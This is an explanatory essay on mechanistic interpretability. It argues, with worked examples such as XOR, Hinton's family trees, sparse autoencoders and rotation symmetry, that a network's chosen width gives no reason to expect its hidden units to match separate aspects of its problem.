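# Why a network's hidden units need not match separate aspects of its problem

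## Hidden units, width and features

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Data, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, passes through a series of layers and comes out as a prediction. The layers between the input and the output consist of hidden units, each of which produces one number for each input. Training changes the adjustable numbers until the predictions are good, but it normally doesn't change how many units there are. Engineers choose the number of units beforehand, mostly based on their budget and what their hardware handles well.

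Designers choose the number of hidden units in a network without first working out how many meaningful aspects its problem has, so that number gives no reason to expect one unit per aspect. People who look inside a trained network often start out hoping for such a match, with one unit for plural nouns and another for French. Judging how far the argument from the number of units goes requires some terms that are easy to confuse.

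### What one unit computes

A hidden layer computes

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming into the layer and h is the list going out. W is a table of weights with one row for each unit, b holds one extra number for each unit, and f is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on every entry separately. A common choice for f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. So a unit multiplies each incoming number by the matching weight in its row, adds up the products, adds its entry of b, and puts the total through f. The result is the unit's activation on that input.

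Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example in *Neuron Interpretation* that is small enough to check by hand and omits the bias b. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first unit has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its total is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second unit's total is about 1.57. The third unit has only negative weights and a total of −3.02, which ReLU turns into 0. The layer's activations are therefore (0.67, 1.57, 0).

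The width of a layer is the length of h, here three. Lecture notes for *PHY 835* (2024), a University of Wisconsin–Madison course on machine learning in physics, list width among the hyperparameters, the settings that stay fixed while training changes the weights. The hyperparameters determine a family of functions, and the weights determine which function in that family the network computes.

### Two places in a real model

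Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion weights, gives a sense of scale. It is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a "model dimension" of 4,096 and a "feed-forward dimension" of 14,336. The last two numbers are the widths of different parts of the network.

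The 4,096 numbers make up the residual stream. For every token the model carries a running list of that length from the first layer to the last. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the list. Each one computes an update from it and adds the update back in:

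new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the stream is the token's initial list plus everything the blocks have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this by unrolling the sum. Researchers describe the blocks as reading from the stream and writing to it.

The 14,336 numbers sit inside an MLP block. In its textbook form the block computes

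MLP(r) = W₂ f(W₁r + b₁) + b₂

W₁ expands the 4,096 numbers of the stream, r, to 14,336. The function f acts on each of those, and W₂ converts the results back to 4,096 numbers so that the model can add them to the stream. The numbers between f and W₂ are the activations of the MLP neurons. Each layer has 14,336 of these neurons, and the whole model has 458,752.

In Llama's gated MLP blocks, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activation is σ(g)·u, where σ is again a fixed nonlinear function. Because u can have either sign, the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) therefore count each neuron as two candidates for interpretation, one for each sign.

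The two places differ in size, but the more important difference is that a nonlinear function acts on each number separately inside the MLP block. This gives the individual neurons a special status (they form a "privileged basis") that the individual numbers of the residual stream don't have. It is therefore useful to reserve "neuron" for units that come after such a function, and to use "unit" for the entries of either list. The output of an MLP block is easy to confuse with its neurons, but it has 4,096 entries, each of which is a mixture of all 14,336 neurons.

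### Activations as points in a space

Three numbers fix a point in ordinary space, and 14,336 numbers fix a point in a space of 14,336 dimensions. Nobody can picture the larger space, but the arithmetic is the same. For each input, the layer's activations fix a point in this space. Each unit is one axis, and its activation is the point's coordinate on that axis.

Activations can also be measured along directions other than the unit axes. A direction gives each unit a weight, and the reading along it comes from multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. For Feucht and Bau's activations (0.67, 1.57, 0) and the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), the reading is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 1.57, or about 1.66. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. An experimenter can also move the activations along the direction in the example by adding a multiple of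 (0.6, 0.8, 0) to them, and then watch what happens to the output.

The idea that networks store information along straight directions is a contested hypothesis. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite cases where a curved surface or a nonlinear interaction describes the representation better. The hypothesis still gives a simple way to state the main question, which is whether a meaningful direction coincides with the axis of a single unit.

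### Aspects of the problem and features of the network

"Something meaningful" can refer to an aspect of the problem or to a feature of the network. An aspect of the problem is a property that a person can name without opening the network, such as the number of a noun, the language of a passage or the colour of a shape. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) hypothesised that learning algorithms succeed or fail partly according to how well their representations untangle the "explanatory factors" behind the data. A feature is something that the network itself represents and uses, whether in one unit, in several or along a direction. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature of a given concept only if its activation predicts that the concept is present and changing that activation changes the network's behaviour where the concept is relevant.

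A network's features may not match the aspects people see in its problem, however its hidden units represent those features. The network may perform well enough without representing an aspect that seems obvious to people, and it may rely on a distinction that nobody has a word for.

The literature uses the term "feature" more loosely. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines a feature as a property of the input, such as being Python code, which is closer to what an aspect is. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), the word means one unit in a second network that researchers train to analyse the first. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that neurons, directions and circuit components are all among the things called features, and treats the ambiguity as a sign of real disagreement about the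 right level of analysis. Some of the ambiguity, though, comes simply from using one word for different things. To clear this up, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle, which is the thing inside the system that does the representing, and the content, which is what it represents. Which contents a network has learned is a different question from whether their vehicles are single neurons.

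### Local and distributed representation

The oldest vocabulary for that inquiry comes from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). In a local representation, each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses coloured shapes to compare codes, following the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose a layer must tell four such items apart, and every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Here are three ways to do it.

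| Item | Local code (units A, B, C, D) | Property code (units red, blue, circle, square) | Mixed code (units P, Q, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| Red square | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 |
| Blue square | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

The local code is the easiest to read. Unit A is on for red circles and for nothing else.

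The property code is distributed because each item turns on two units and each unit is on for two items. Yet each unit still has an obvious meaning. Hinton and colleagues describe how a unit stands for a set of items, and the network picks out an item as the only one that belongs to every set whose unit is on. For example, when the "red" and "circle" units are both on, the item must be the red circle.

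In the mixed code, no unit stands for anything a person would think to name. P is on for everything except the blue circle, Q for everything except the red square, and R for everything except the red circle. But Q + R gives the colour, with 1 for both red items and 2 for both blue ones, and P + R gives the shape, with 1 for circles and 2 for squares. Two directions therefore match the two aspects exactly, although no single unit matches either. The code also fits four items into three units, a small instance of what Olah calls superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Such sums do not always exist, and Olah notes that when a code represents all the coloured shapes with as few on-off units as possible, no weighted sum will pick out most colours or shapes.

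Whether a code is distributed depends on what one counts as an item. Slides from a University of Toronto course compare "distributed" to "moving", which means little until one says relative to what. The property code is distributed over coloured shapes but local over colours.

The local code can also be misread. A + B is 1 for red things and 0 for blue ones, so anyone searching for a "red" direction will find one. Olah thinks such a layer should not count as having a red feature, only features for particular coloured shapes. If a direction predicts an aspect, the information is present, but the network may not use it in that form.

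The main advantage of other codes over a local code is that they need fewer units. With on-off units, n units can label only n items locally, while n units in free combination have 2ⁿ patterns. Hinton and colleagues worked out a less obvious case, in which units locate a point in a space of k dimensions and each unit switches on anywhere inside a round zone. With n zones of radius r, the accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹. Larger zones make the layer more accurate even though each unit is less precise, because each point then falls inside more zones and moving it crosses more of their boundaries. In six dimensions, doubling the radius improves the accuracy 32-fold. However, only a few points can be present at once, because the patterns for crowded points interfere with one another.

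A monosemantic unit responds to one feature, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when an experimenter changes it. That neuron is monosemantic. It would be polysemantic if it were just as active on legal citations and changing it also affected how the model handled them.

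A unit can belong to a distributed code and still be monosemantic, as "red" is in the property code. Whether the things a unit responds to are "unrelated" is a human judgement, and sometimes a shaky one. Feucht and Bau repeat an example from research on language models, in which a small model might have one feature for text in capitals where a large one has separate features for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A neuron that responded to all three would look monosemantic to someone who had the concept "capitals" and polysemantic to someone who didn't.

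### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features lie along directions that match no unit, researchers need some way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that takes in the activations h of one layer and tries to rebuild them from a few ingredients. Its encoder computes

z = f(Eh + c)

where z is much longer than h, and E and c hold learned weights. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as Dz + d. Training penalises two things, the error in the rebuilt activations and the total size of the entries of z, so that on any one input most entries end up at zero. Each entry of z has its own column in D, and that column is a direction in the original layer. The result describes h as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for example, use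 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B that are eight times as wide as what they take in, which makes 32,768 entries for the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream.

Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder takes in an MLP block's input and its decoder is trained to match the block's output. A transcoder is therefore a wide, sparse substitute for the block's whole computation. Others had suggested the idea before Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored it in depth in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They read the examples that most activated 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, without knowing which features came from which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. Transcoders have since grown large, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses a set of Qwen-3 transcoders with 163,840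 features each.

That figure, like the 32,768, is a width somebody chose. Researchers usually call the entries of z "features", but an entry is a feature only if the original network uses its direction. Barez and colleagues warn that many entries may have no causal role in the network.

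## The argument from a width chosen in advance

Somebody chose the width of the original network too, and the case against expecting one unit per aspect starts from that choice:

1. Designers fix the width of a layer before training, for reasons of cost and hardware.
2. The aspects of the problem do not depend on the width they pick.
3. Training corrects a network's outputs and does not check what its units mean.
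4. Therefore, before anyone looks inside the trained network, there is no reason to expect one unit per aspect.

This conclusion concerns what to expect before examining the units. Someone who has examined them may have excellent reasons to think that some match aspects of the problem, but those reasons come from the examination, not from the width.

### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 was already true of ordinary practice in 1986. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network to produce the right relatives when given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt". He would have preferred a network that could fill in any missing term, but it would have been bigger and learned more slowly, so he settled for the simpler case. He called his choice of layout "somewhat arbitrary". *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton's later review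 of the field, explains that one layer was deliberately limited to six units so that all the information about a person had to pass through a narrow bottleneck. Designers do sometimes pick a width for its effect on the representation, then, but Hinton doesn't present the six as a count of aspects.

Premise 2 is the easiest to accept, because the aspects of a problem don't depend on the network's width. For example, the subject of a sentence is singular or plural whether a layer has 4,096 units or 14,336. The features a network learns may well depend on its width, since a narrow layer has to leave some out or pack them together, but the premise is only about aspects. The number of aspects also isn't very definite, since people can nearly always name one more property of a problem. This makes it even harder to see how a width chosen in advance could match it.

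Premise 3 needs the most care. Hinton's training procedure reduces the error

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the activation of an output unit, d is the value it should have, and the sum runs over all output units and all training examples. No hidden unit appears in the formula. Training adjusts a hidden unit's weights only according to how they affect the outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same error, however their hidden units divide the work. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* adds that there are typically a very large number of "qualitatively different perfect solutions".

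In practice, the error often includes a term that does depend on the inside of the network. Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. This technique, called weight decay, amounts to adding the sum of the squared weights to the error. But penalizing large weights doesn't in itself favor giving each unit one job, and it can even work against that, as the XOR example below shows.

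The error also doesn't determine which of the many perfect solutions training will reach. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so plotting one neuron's activation at every position shows everything that neuron does. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred the first network by picking images they liked from sets of 15, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and added neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They made the second network by giving the same layers new random weights and training them by gradient descent to draw the skull.

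The bred network has separate neurons for the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network produces an effectively identical skull from a disorderly patchwork, much of which looks nothing like a skull, and the two sides of the face become symmetric only at the output. Changing single weights in the bred network had effects such as opening the mouth wider, while doing so in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

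This is good evidence that a network's outputs don't determine what its units mean. The layers had room for a tidy arrangement, since the bred weights fit in them, but gradient descent didn't find it. The experiment also shows that how people obtain a network can matter a great deal to whether its neurons are meaningful, so training affects meanings even though it doesn't check them. Nobody fixed the size of the bred network in advance, but the two networks differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to that. Both are also toy networks that each draw one picture, and people's tastes guided the bred one.

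### XOR with two units and with four

XOR takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network without hidden units can't do this. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* makes the point with the mirror-image task, in which the output should be 1 when the inputs agree, and which no choice of two weights and a threshold can solve. Two ReLU units are enough, and there is more than one way to use them:

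counting solution: ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

difference solution: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

A layer of width four can hold both solutions, each at half weight. Its output is ½·ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) + ½·ReLU(a − b) + ½·ReLU(b − a). The table covers all four possible inputs, so it is a complete check.

| a, b | ReLU(a+b) | ReLU(a+b−1) | Counting output | ReLU(a−b) | ReLU(b−a) | Difference output | Four-unit output |
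|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

In the counting solution, one unit gives the number of inputs that are on, and the other is active only when both are. In the difference solution, one unit is active only when a is on without b, and the other only when b is on without a. Someone who knew only that the layer had two units and solved the task perfectly couldn't say which pair of meanings to expect. The solutions also compute different functions, since at a = b = ½ the counting solution gives 1 and the difference solution gives 0. That input isn't part of the task, so both solutions have the same training error.

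With four units, the choice becomes continuous. Any mixture with weight p on the counting solution and 1 − p on the difference solution gives the right answers. When p is 0 or 1, only two units affect the output, and for any p in between, all four do. The problem is the same in every case, so we can't infer how many aspects it has from the number of units that affect the output.

Weight decay can push towards the crowded version. Hinton noticed that it sometimes gave two units very similar weights, each half as big as one unit would need for the same job, because (½w)² + (½w)² is only half of w². Something similar happens here if one counts only the output weights. Their squares add up to 5 for the counting solution, 2 for the difference solution and 1.75 for the half-and-half mixture. (The incoming weights pull the other way, because four units have more of them.)

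Each of the four units has a meaning that takes only a few words to state, but the example shows that the width and the task together don't determine those meanings.

### Duede's argument from distribution

The philosopher Eamon Duede reached a similar conclusion from the way networks spread information over their units. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), he asks whether scientists can interpret the parts of a trained network as representing parts of the system it predicts. They can usually do this with a linear regression, because nearly every term corresponds to something observed. They can't do it with a lattice gas automaton, a grid with simple rules that physicists used to imitate flowing liquids, even though the whole grid tracks the flow. Duede considers neural networks closer to the lattice gas. His doubts are about the hidden layers, since he accepts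 that the input and output layers represent things in the world, such as a height in centimetres.

Duede considers two readings of the word "distributed". In the first, from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, each unit stands for a set of items, as the "red" unit did for the coloured shapes. Duede objects that this assumes units have contents, which is the point in dispute. On the second, stronger reading, every weight on every unit takes part in computing every content. Changing one weight therefore affects the computation of every content, just as altering a function in one place alters its whole Fourier transform (its breakdown into waves). Adding one training example, adjusting the learning rate or simply training again will change the weights, and so change what every unit contributes. Duede concludes that there is no a priori reason to suspect that individual units have discrete, meaningful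 contents. He also quotes a 1986 remark, which he credits to Hinton, that units "may have no particular meaning as individuals".

This is a sound warning against presuming fixed meanings. But Duede also treats the instability itself as a reason to deny that units have specifiable contents, and that doesn't follow.

For one thing, a change in a weight can be too small to matter. Replacing ReLU(a − b) with ReLU(1.01a − b) in the difference solution changes the unit's activations on the four inputs, in the order of the table, from 0, 0, 1, 0 to 0, 0, 1.01, 0.01. The unit still picks out "a without b". The other hidden unit's activations don't change, because the altered weight doesn't feed into it. Retraining can change every weight, but it may not change them enough to alter what the units respond to.

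A hidden unit can also have a real meaning in one training run without having the same meaning in every run. Chance helps determine which unit does which job. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) started a network with four hidden units from weights of exactly zero. After 3,000 rounds of training, the units were still identical and the accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. When the weights started at small random values, the units became different and the accuracy reached 100%. The numbering of the units is also arbitrary, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the outputs. The meaning that unit 3 has in one run can therefore belong to unit 40 in the next. For this reason, *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) matches units across runs by their incoming and outgoing weights before comparing them.

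Researchers have measured how much does survive by comparing independently trained networks. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), the first direct comparison of such image networks, in 2016, found that groups of units cover subspaces common to the networks, while the individual units do not match. It also cites a 2024 test on five separately trained copies of the language model GPT-2, in which only 1–5% of neurons met the threshold for being universal. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes pairs of toy networks trained on 64 known features, with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair differed only in their random start. They learned many of the same features but arranged them differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart that correlated with it at 0.5 or more.

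So far this favours Duede, but the stable minority is not due to chance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) counted matching neurons between pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed, and found that the count followed a power law in model size. When the researchers shuffled one model's activations, so that they compared responses to different text, only about 20–100 matches remained and the trend disappeared.

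A low match between runs doesn't prove that the units are meaningless either. Over the four XOR inputs, the correlation between any unit of the counting solution and any unit of the difference solution is either 0 or −⅓. A matching test would find no units in common between the two networks, although every unit in both has a clear meaning.

### Hinton's family trees

Hinton's 1986 network is the classic case of meaningful units in a layer whose width was chosen in advance. It learned two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. The trees contain 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer", and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about what any two people had in common. The information about the person then had to pass through a bottleneck layer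 of six units.

After 1,500 passes through the training facts, Hinton looked at the weights into those six units and found that several encoded aspects of the people that nobody had supplied. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians, a distinction most of the other units ignored. Unit 2 encoded the person's generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate activation. Another unit encoded the branch of the family (unit 6 in the original paper, unit 4 in the caption of *Connectionist Learning Procedures*).

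No unit encoded the person's sex, which is an obvious aspect of a family tree. Hinton argues that this information was of little use for the task, because words like "aunt" and "father" already fix the sex of the answer, and the starting person's sex adds nothing. In the separate group of six units that encoded the relationship, one unit encoded only the sex of the answer. When Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had held back, it got all four right in one run and three in another.

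Single units in this network did turn out to be meaningful, so the argument doesn't show that single units never are. The width wasn't what made them meaningful, though, since Hinton names three aspects for six units, and the number of units would have been a poor guide to the number of aspects. The task explains more. Family relationships are easier to work out from a few general rules, such as that an Italian's father is Italian, and those rules depend on nationality and generation.

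That explains why the layer contains the information, but not why nationality ended up mostly in one unit, when a combination of several would have carried it just as well. A recent informal re-run, *Family trees / kinship task*, suggests this part of the result is fragile. It kept the layout of the layers but used a different nonlinear function, a different error measure, larger starting weights and no weight decay. Six of ten random starts fitted all the training facts. In the run it describes in detail, three units separate English from Italian, two carry generation with opposite signs and three distinguish the branches. Two of those units carry both nationality and branch, so the aspects are all present but no longer neatly sorted by unit. Since the re-run changed so many things together, it can't show which mattered. One candidate is weight decay, which Hinton added to make the weights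 readable.

### The claim that features are fundamental

The best-known modern case for meaningful neurons is *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. It proposes that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that people can rigorously study and understand them. The researchers called this speculative, but after spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, they believed that the typical neuron is understandable.

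Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own angle. Images generated to excite one of these neurons contained curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated one detector, its activation faded and the detector for the next angle became active. They could also build a working substitute by setting the weights by hand. They report finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any small change in training can change what units respond to.

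The same essay describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues therefore defined a feature as a direction and treated the single neuron as an often convenient case. Readers have tended to overlook this qualification. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls Olah and colleagues perhaps the strongest proponents of the view that single units represent concepts, and lists Duede with the sceptics. He sides with the sceptics because such units often respond only weakly to their supposed concept and don't play its role in the prediction. Yet a feature spread over fifty neurons would satisfy Olah and colleagues' definition. Their definition is therefore compatible with the argument from width, and so is their claim about the typical neuron, which is an observation.

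### Tuned widths and spare units

One objection to premise 1 is that people often try several widths and keep the one that works best for the task, so the width they choose may carry information about the problem.

Birchfield ran a small experiment in which networks had to tell points in a disk from points in a ring around it. He trained networks of seven widths, with five random starts for each width.

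| Hidden units | Accuracy from the worst start | From the best start | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 73.3% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 95.8% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 100% | 89.5% |
| 4, 6, 8 or 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Tuning finds only a minimum width here, since 16 units do as well as four. That minimum isn't a count of the problem's aspects. A person would describe the problem with a single aspect, the distance from the centre, but each hidden unit can only make one straight cut across the plane, and it takes several cuts to enclose a disk. The minimum also depends on training. Three units can represent a perfect solution, but only one of the five starts found it, so anyone tuning for reliability would choose four. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* similarly reports that training rarely gets stuck if the network has a few more units than the task requires. Tuned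 widths will therefore tend to exceed even the number of units a solution needs.

Tuning can do better when researchers look at the units as well as the score. *Interpretable machine learning of amino acid patterns in proteins* (2023) used restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn the statistical patterns in unlabelled data. The researchers kept the number of hidden units small, trained many copies and grouped the units by similarity. With up to three hidden units for one kind of protein structure (alpha-helices) and two for another (beta-sheets), almost every copy learned the same set. With more units, the units and groups no longer matched one to one, and the copies learned different sets. The models' fit to the data also stopped improving at about three units.

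This is an exception to the usual picture, because the chosen width reflects something about the data. But the researchers discovered that by comparing units across many runs, and there was no reason to expect it from the number three alone. The groups are also recurring patterns, which isn't quite the same as being aspects that a person could have named without looking.

The other objection is that having more hidden units than aspects does no harm, because the network can leave the spare units unused and give each of the rest a single aspect. Unused units do occur. *Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization* (2017) describes a version of the same kind of network in which the connecting weights cannot be negative. This makes the hidden units compete to explain the data, since one can contribute more only if others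 contribute less. If fewer units are enough, the surplus ones should go unused, and the number still in use gives an estimate of how many the data requires.

That result depends on the constraint. In ordinary training, the surplus units can just as well stay active, like the four units that share XOR or the pairs of half-strength units that Hinton saw. A silent unit isn't always spare, either. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* notes that in Boltzmann machines, noise in the estimated weight changes gives units a surprisingly strong tendency to get stuck permanently on or off. Even if all the spare units fell silent, each remaining unit could still represent a mixture of aspects. The objection shows that a large width makes a match possible, but predicting a match would require some reason why training produces one.

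### No reason to expect a match, or reason to expect none

Choosing a network's width in advance gives no reason to expect its hidden units to match separate aspects of its problem, but it gives no reason to expect a mismatch either. Suppose an architect gives a theatre 300 seats before anyone knows what will be on. That number is no reason to expect an audience of 300, or to expect people to share seats or sprawl across two. Most people will take one seat each because of the armrests, however many seats there are. Something in a network might similarly encourage each unit to match a separate aspect, for example the nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately.

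Duede makes both claims. His premises support the claim that there is no a priori reason to suspect meaningful units. But he also predicts that the contents of a distributed network must be "either highly contingent or completely arbitrary", and curve detectors count against that. Someone who thinks there is reason to expect no match will skip single neurons and go straight to other directions, whereas someone who merely lacks a reason to expect a match should check the neurons first, since they are the easiest to check.

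Counting solutions doesn't establish the stronger claim that a match is improbable. A task has many perfect solutions, and perhaps only a small fraction of them give each aspect its own unit. That would make a match improbable if training were equally likely to reach any of them, but it isn't. Hinton's procedure reached fairly clean units, the re-run reached mixed ones from the same layout, and nobody could have predicted either outcome from the six units in the bottleneck. A reason to expect mismatch has to come from elsewhere. Two candidates that don't depend on when somebody chose the width are a symmetry that makes rotated axes as good as the units' own, and a surplus of features over units that forces some features to share units.

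## Why equal numbers would not be enough

Even if a layer happened to have as many units as its problem has aspects, and the network represented all the aspects, each unit could still carry a mixture of them. How likely this is depends on whether anything in the network or its training treats the units' axes differently from other directions in the layer's activation space.

### Rotating a linear layer

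In the simplest case, the hidden layer has no nonlinear function. It computes h = Wx, and the next layer computes the output y = Vh, so y = VWx. Now take any invertible matrix Q, which recombines the units in a way that another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. Replace the incoming weights W with QW and the outgoing weights V with VQ⁻¹. The output is then

(VQ⁻¹)(QW)x = V(Q⁻¹Q)Wx = VWx

The hidden units have changed, but the output is the same for every possible input. (The two XOR solutions agreed only on the four inputs that made up the task.)

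For a small example, let the input be (b, t), where b is the amount of bass in a sound and t the amount of treble, and let W and V pass both numbers on unchanged. Unit 1 then gives the bass and unit 2 the treble. Rotating the units by 45 degrees means using

Q = (1/√2) [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

which turns unit 1 into (b − t)/√2 and unit 2 into (b + t)/√2.

| Bass, treble | Original units | Rotated units | Output of either network |
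|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 1, 1 |

There are two aspects and two units, yet each rotated unit mixes both aspects. This mixing loses no information, because the next layer can recover the bass by adding the two units and dividing by √2, and the treble by subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2.

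Rotating the units by 45 degrees happens to give two that someone might think of as loudness and tone, since one is roughly the overall level and the other the balance between low and high. Rotating them by 30 degrees would give the same output, but the first unit would be 0.87b − 0.5t, which is much harder to name.

Training does not favour the original units either. Rotations leave the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so weight decay penalises both networks equally. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the starting weights rotates the whole course of training. When the starting weights are independent draws from the same bell curve, every rotation of them is equally likely, and so is every rotation of the trained units. Two units have only a one-in-nine chance of ending up within five degrees of a match, and in wide layers a near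 match is very unlikely. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, estimate that a feature in a random direction contributes about 1/√d of its magnitude to each of d coordinates, which is 1/64 for a stream with 4,096 coordinates.

The choice of width gives no reason to expect hidden units to match separate aspects of the problem. Rotation symmetry is a reason to expect a mismatch, but only when both the network and its training have it.

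### What a ReLU changes

If we add a ReLU to the hidden layer, the two networks no longer compute the same function. With the original units, the pure treble sound (0, 1) still comes out as (0, 1). With the rotated units, it becomes (−0.71, 0.71), the ReLU turns that into (0, 0.71), and rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5).

Different outgoing weights can't fix this. The even mixture (0.5, 0.5) rotates to (0, 0.71), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the rotated layer has the same activations for this mixture as for a pure treble sound. Later layers therefore can't distinguish the two.

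In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identified which changes remain harmless by looking for matrices A that act before the nonlinear function f and whose effect some matrix B can reproduce after it, so that f(Az) = B f(z) for every z. Without a nonlinear function, any invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, the only invertible matrices that qualify are those that reorder the units, multiply each by a positive number, or do both. Rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) when c is positive, so halving a unit's outgoing weights can offset doubling its incoming ones. A negative c fails, since ReLU(−1) is 0 while −ReLU(1) is −1. With the S-shaped sigmoid function, only reordering qualifies.

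Neither reordering nor positive rescaling mixes units, so what a unit responds to stays the same.

Only these changes work for all weights and inputs, but a particular network may allow others. XOR, for example, allowed a range of solutions with ReLU units. Even the rotation can work in some networks. Suppose bass and treble always lie between 0 and 1, and add a bias of 1 to each rotated unit. The rotated values never fall below −0.71, so every total is positive and ReLU leaves it unchanged. Pure treble becomes (0.29, 1.71), and the next layer can subtract 1 from each value and rotate back to (0, 1).

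Training can make a ReLU layer behave linearly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to reproduce their input after passing it through a ReLU layer. When the hidden layer had biases, training made them all positive, and the neurons behaved linearly. A ReLU ties a network to particular axes only if the inputs fall on both sides of its bend and the later layers depend on the difference.

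Elhage, Hume and colleagues used a task that needs the bend in the ReLU function. The network had to output the absolute value of each input, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three inputs and six neurons, it learned one neuron for the positive side of each input and one for the negative side. Every neuron had a clear meaning even though there were twice as many neurons as inputs, so equal numbers aren't necessary for meaningful units either.

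### Privileged bases in a transformer

A layer has a privileged basis if its architecture or training makes the units' axes different from rotated ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. Without it, a unit is one of infinitely many equally good directions.

MLP neurons have a privileged basis because they apply a nonlinear function. Llama's gated neurons, σ(g)·u, have slightly more freedom than ReLU neurons. The network's output stays the same if the weights behind u are multiplied by any nonzero number, even a negative one, and the outgoing weights are divided by the same number. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore arbitrary, although its axis is not.

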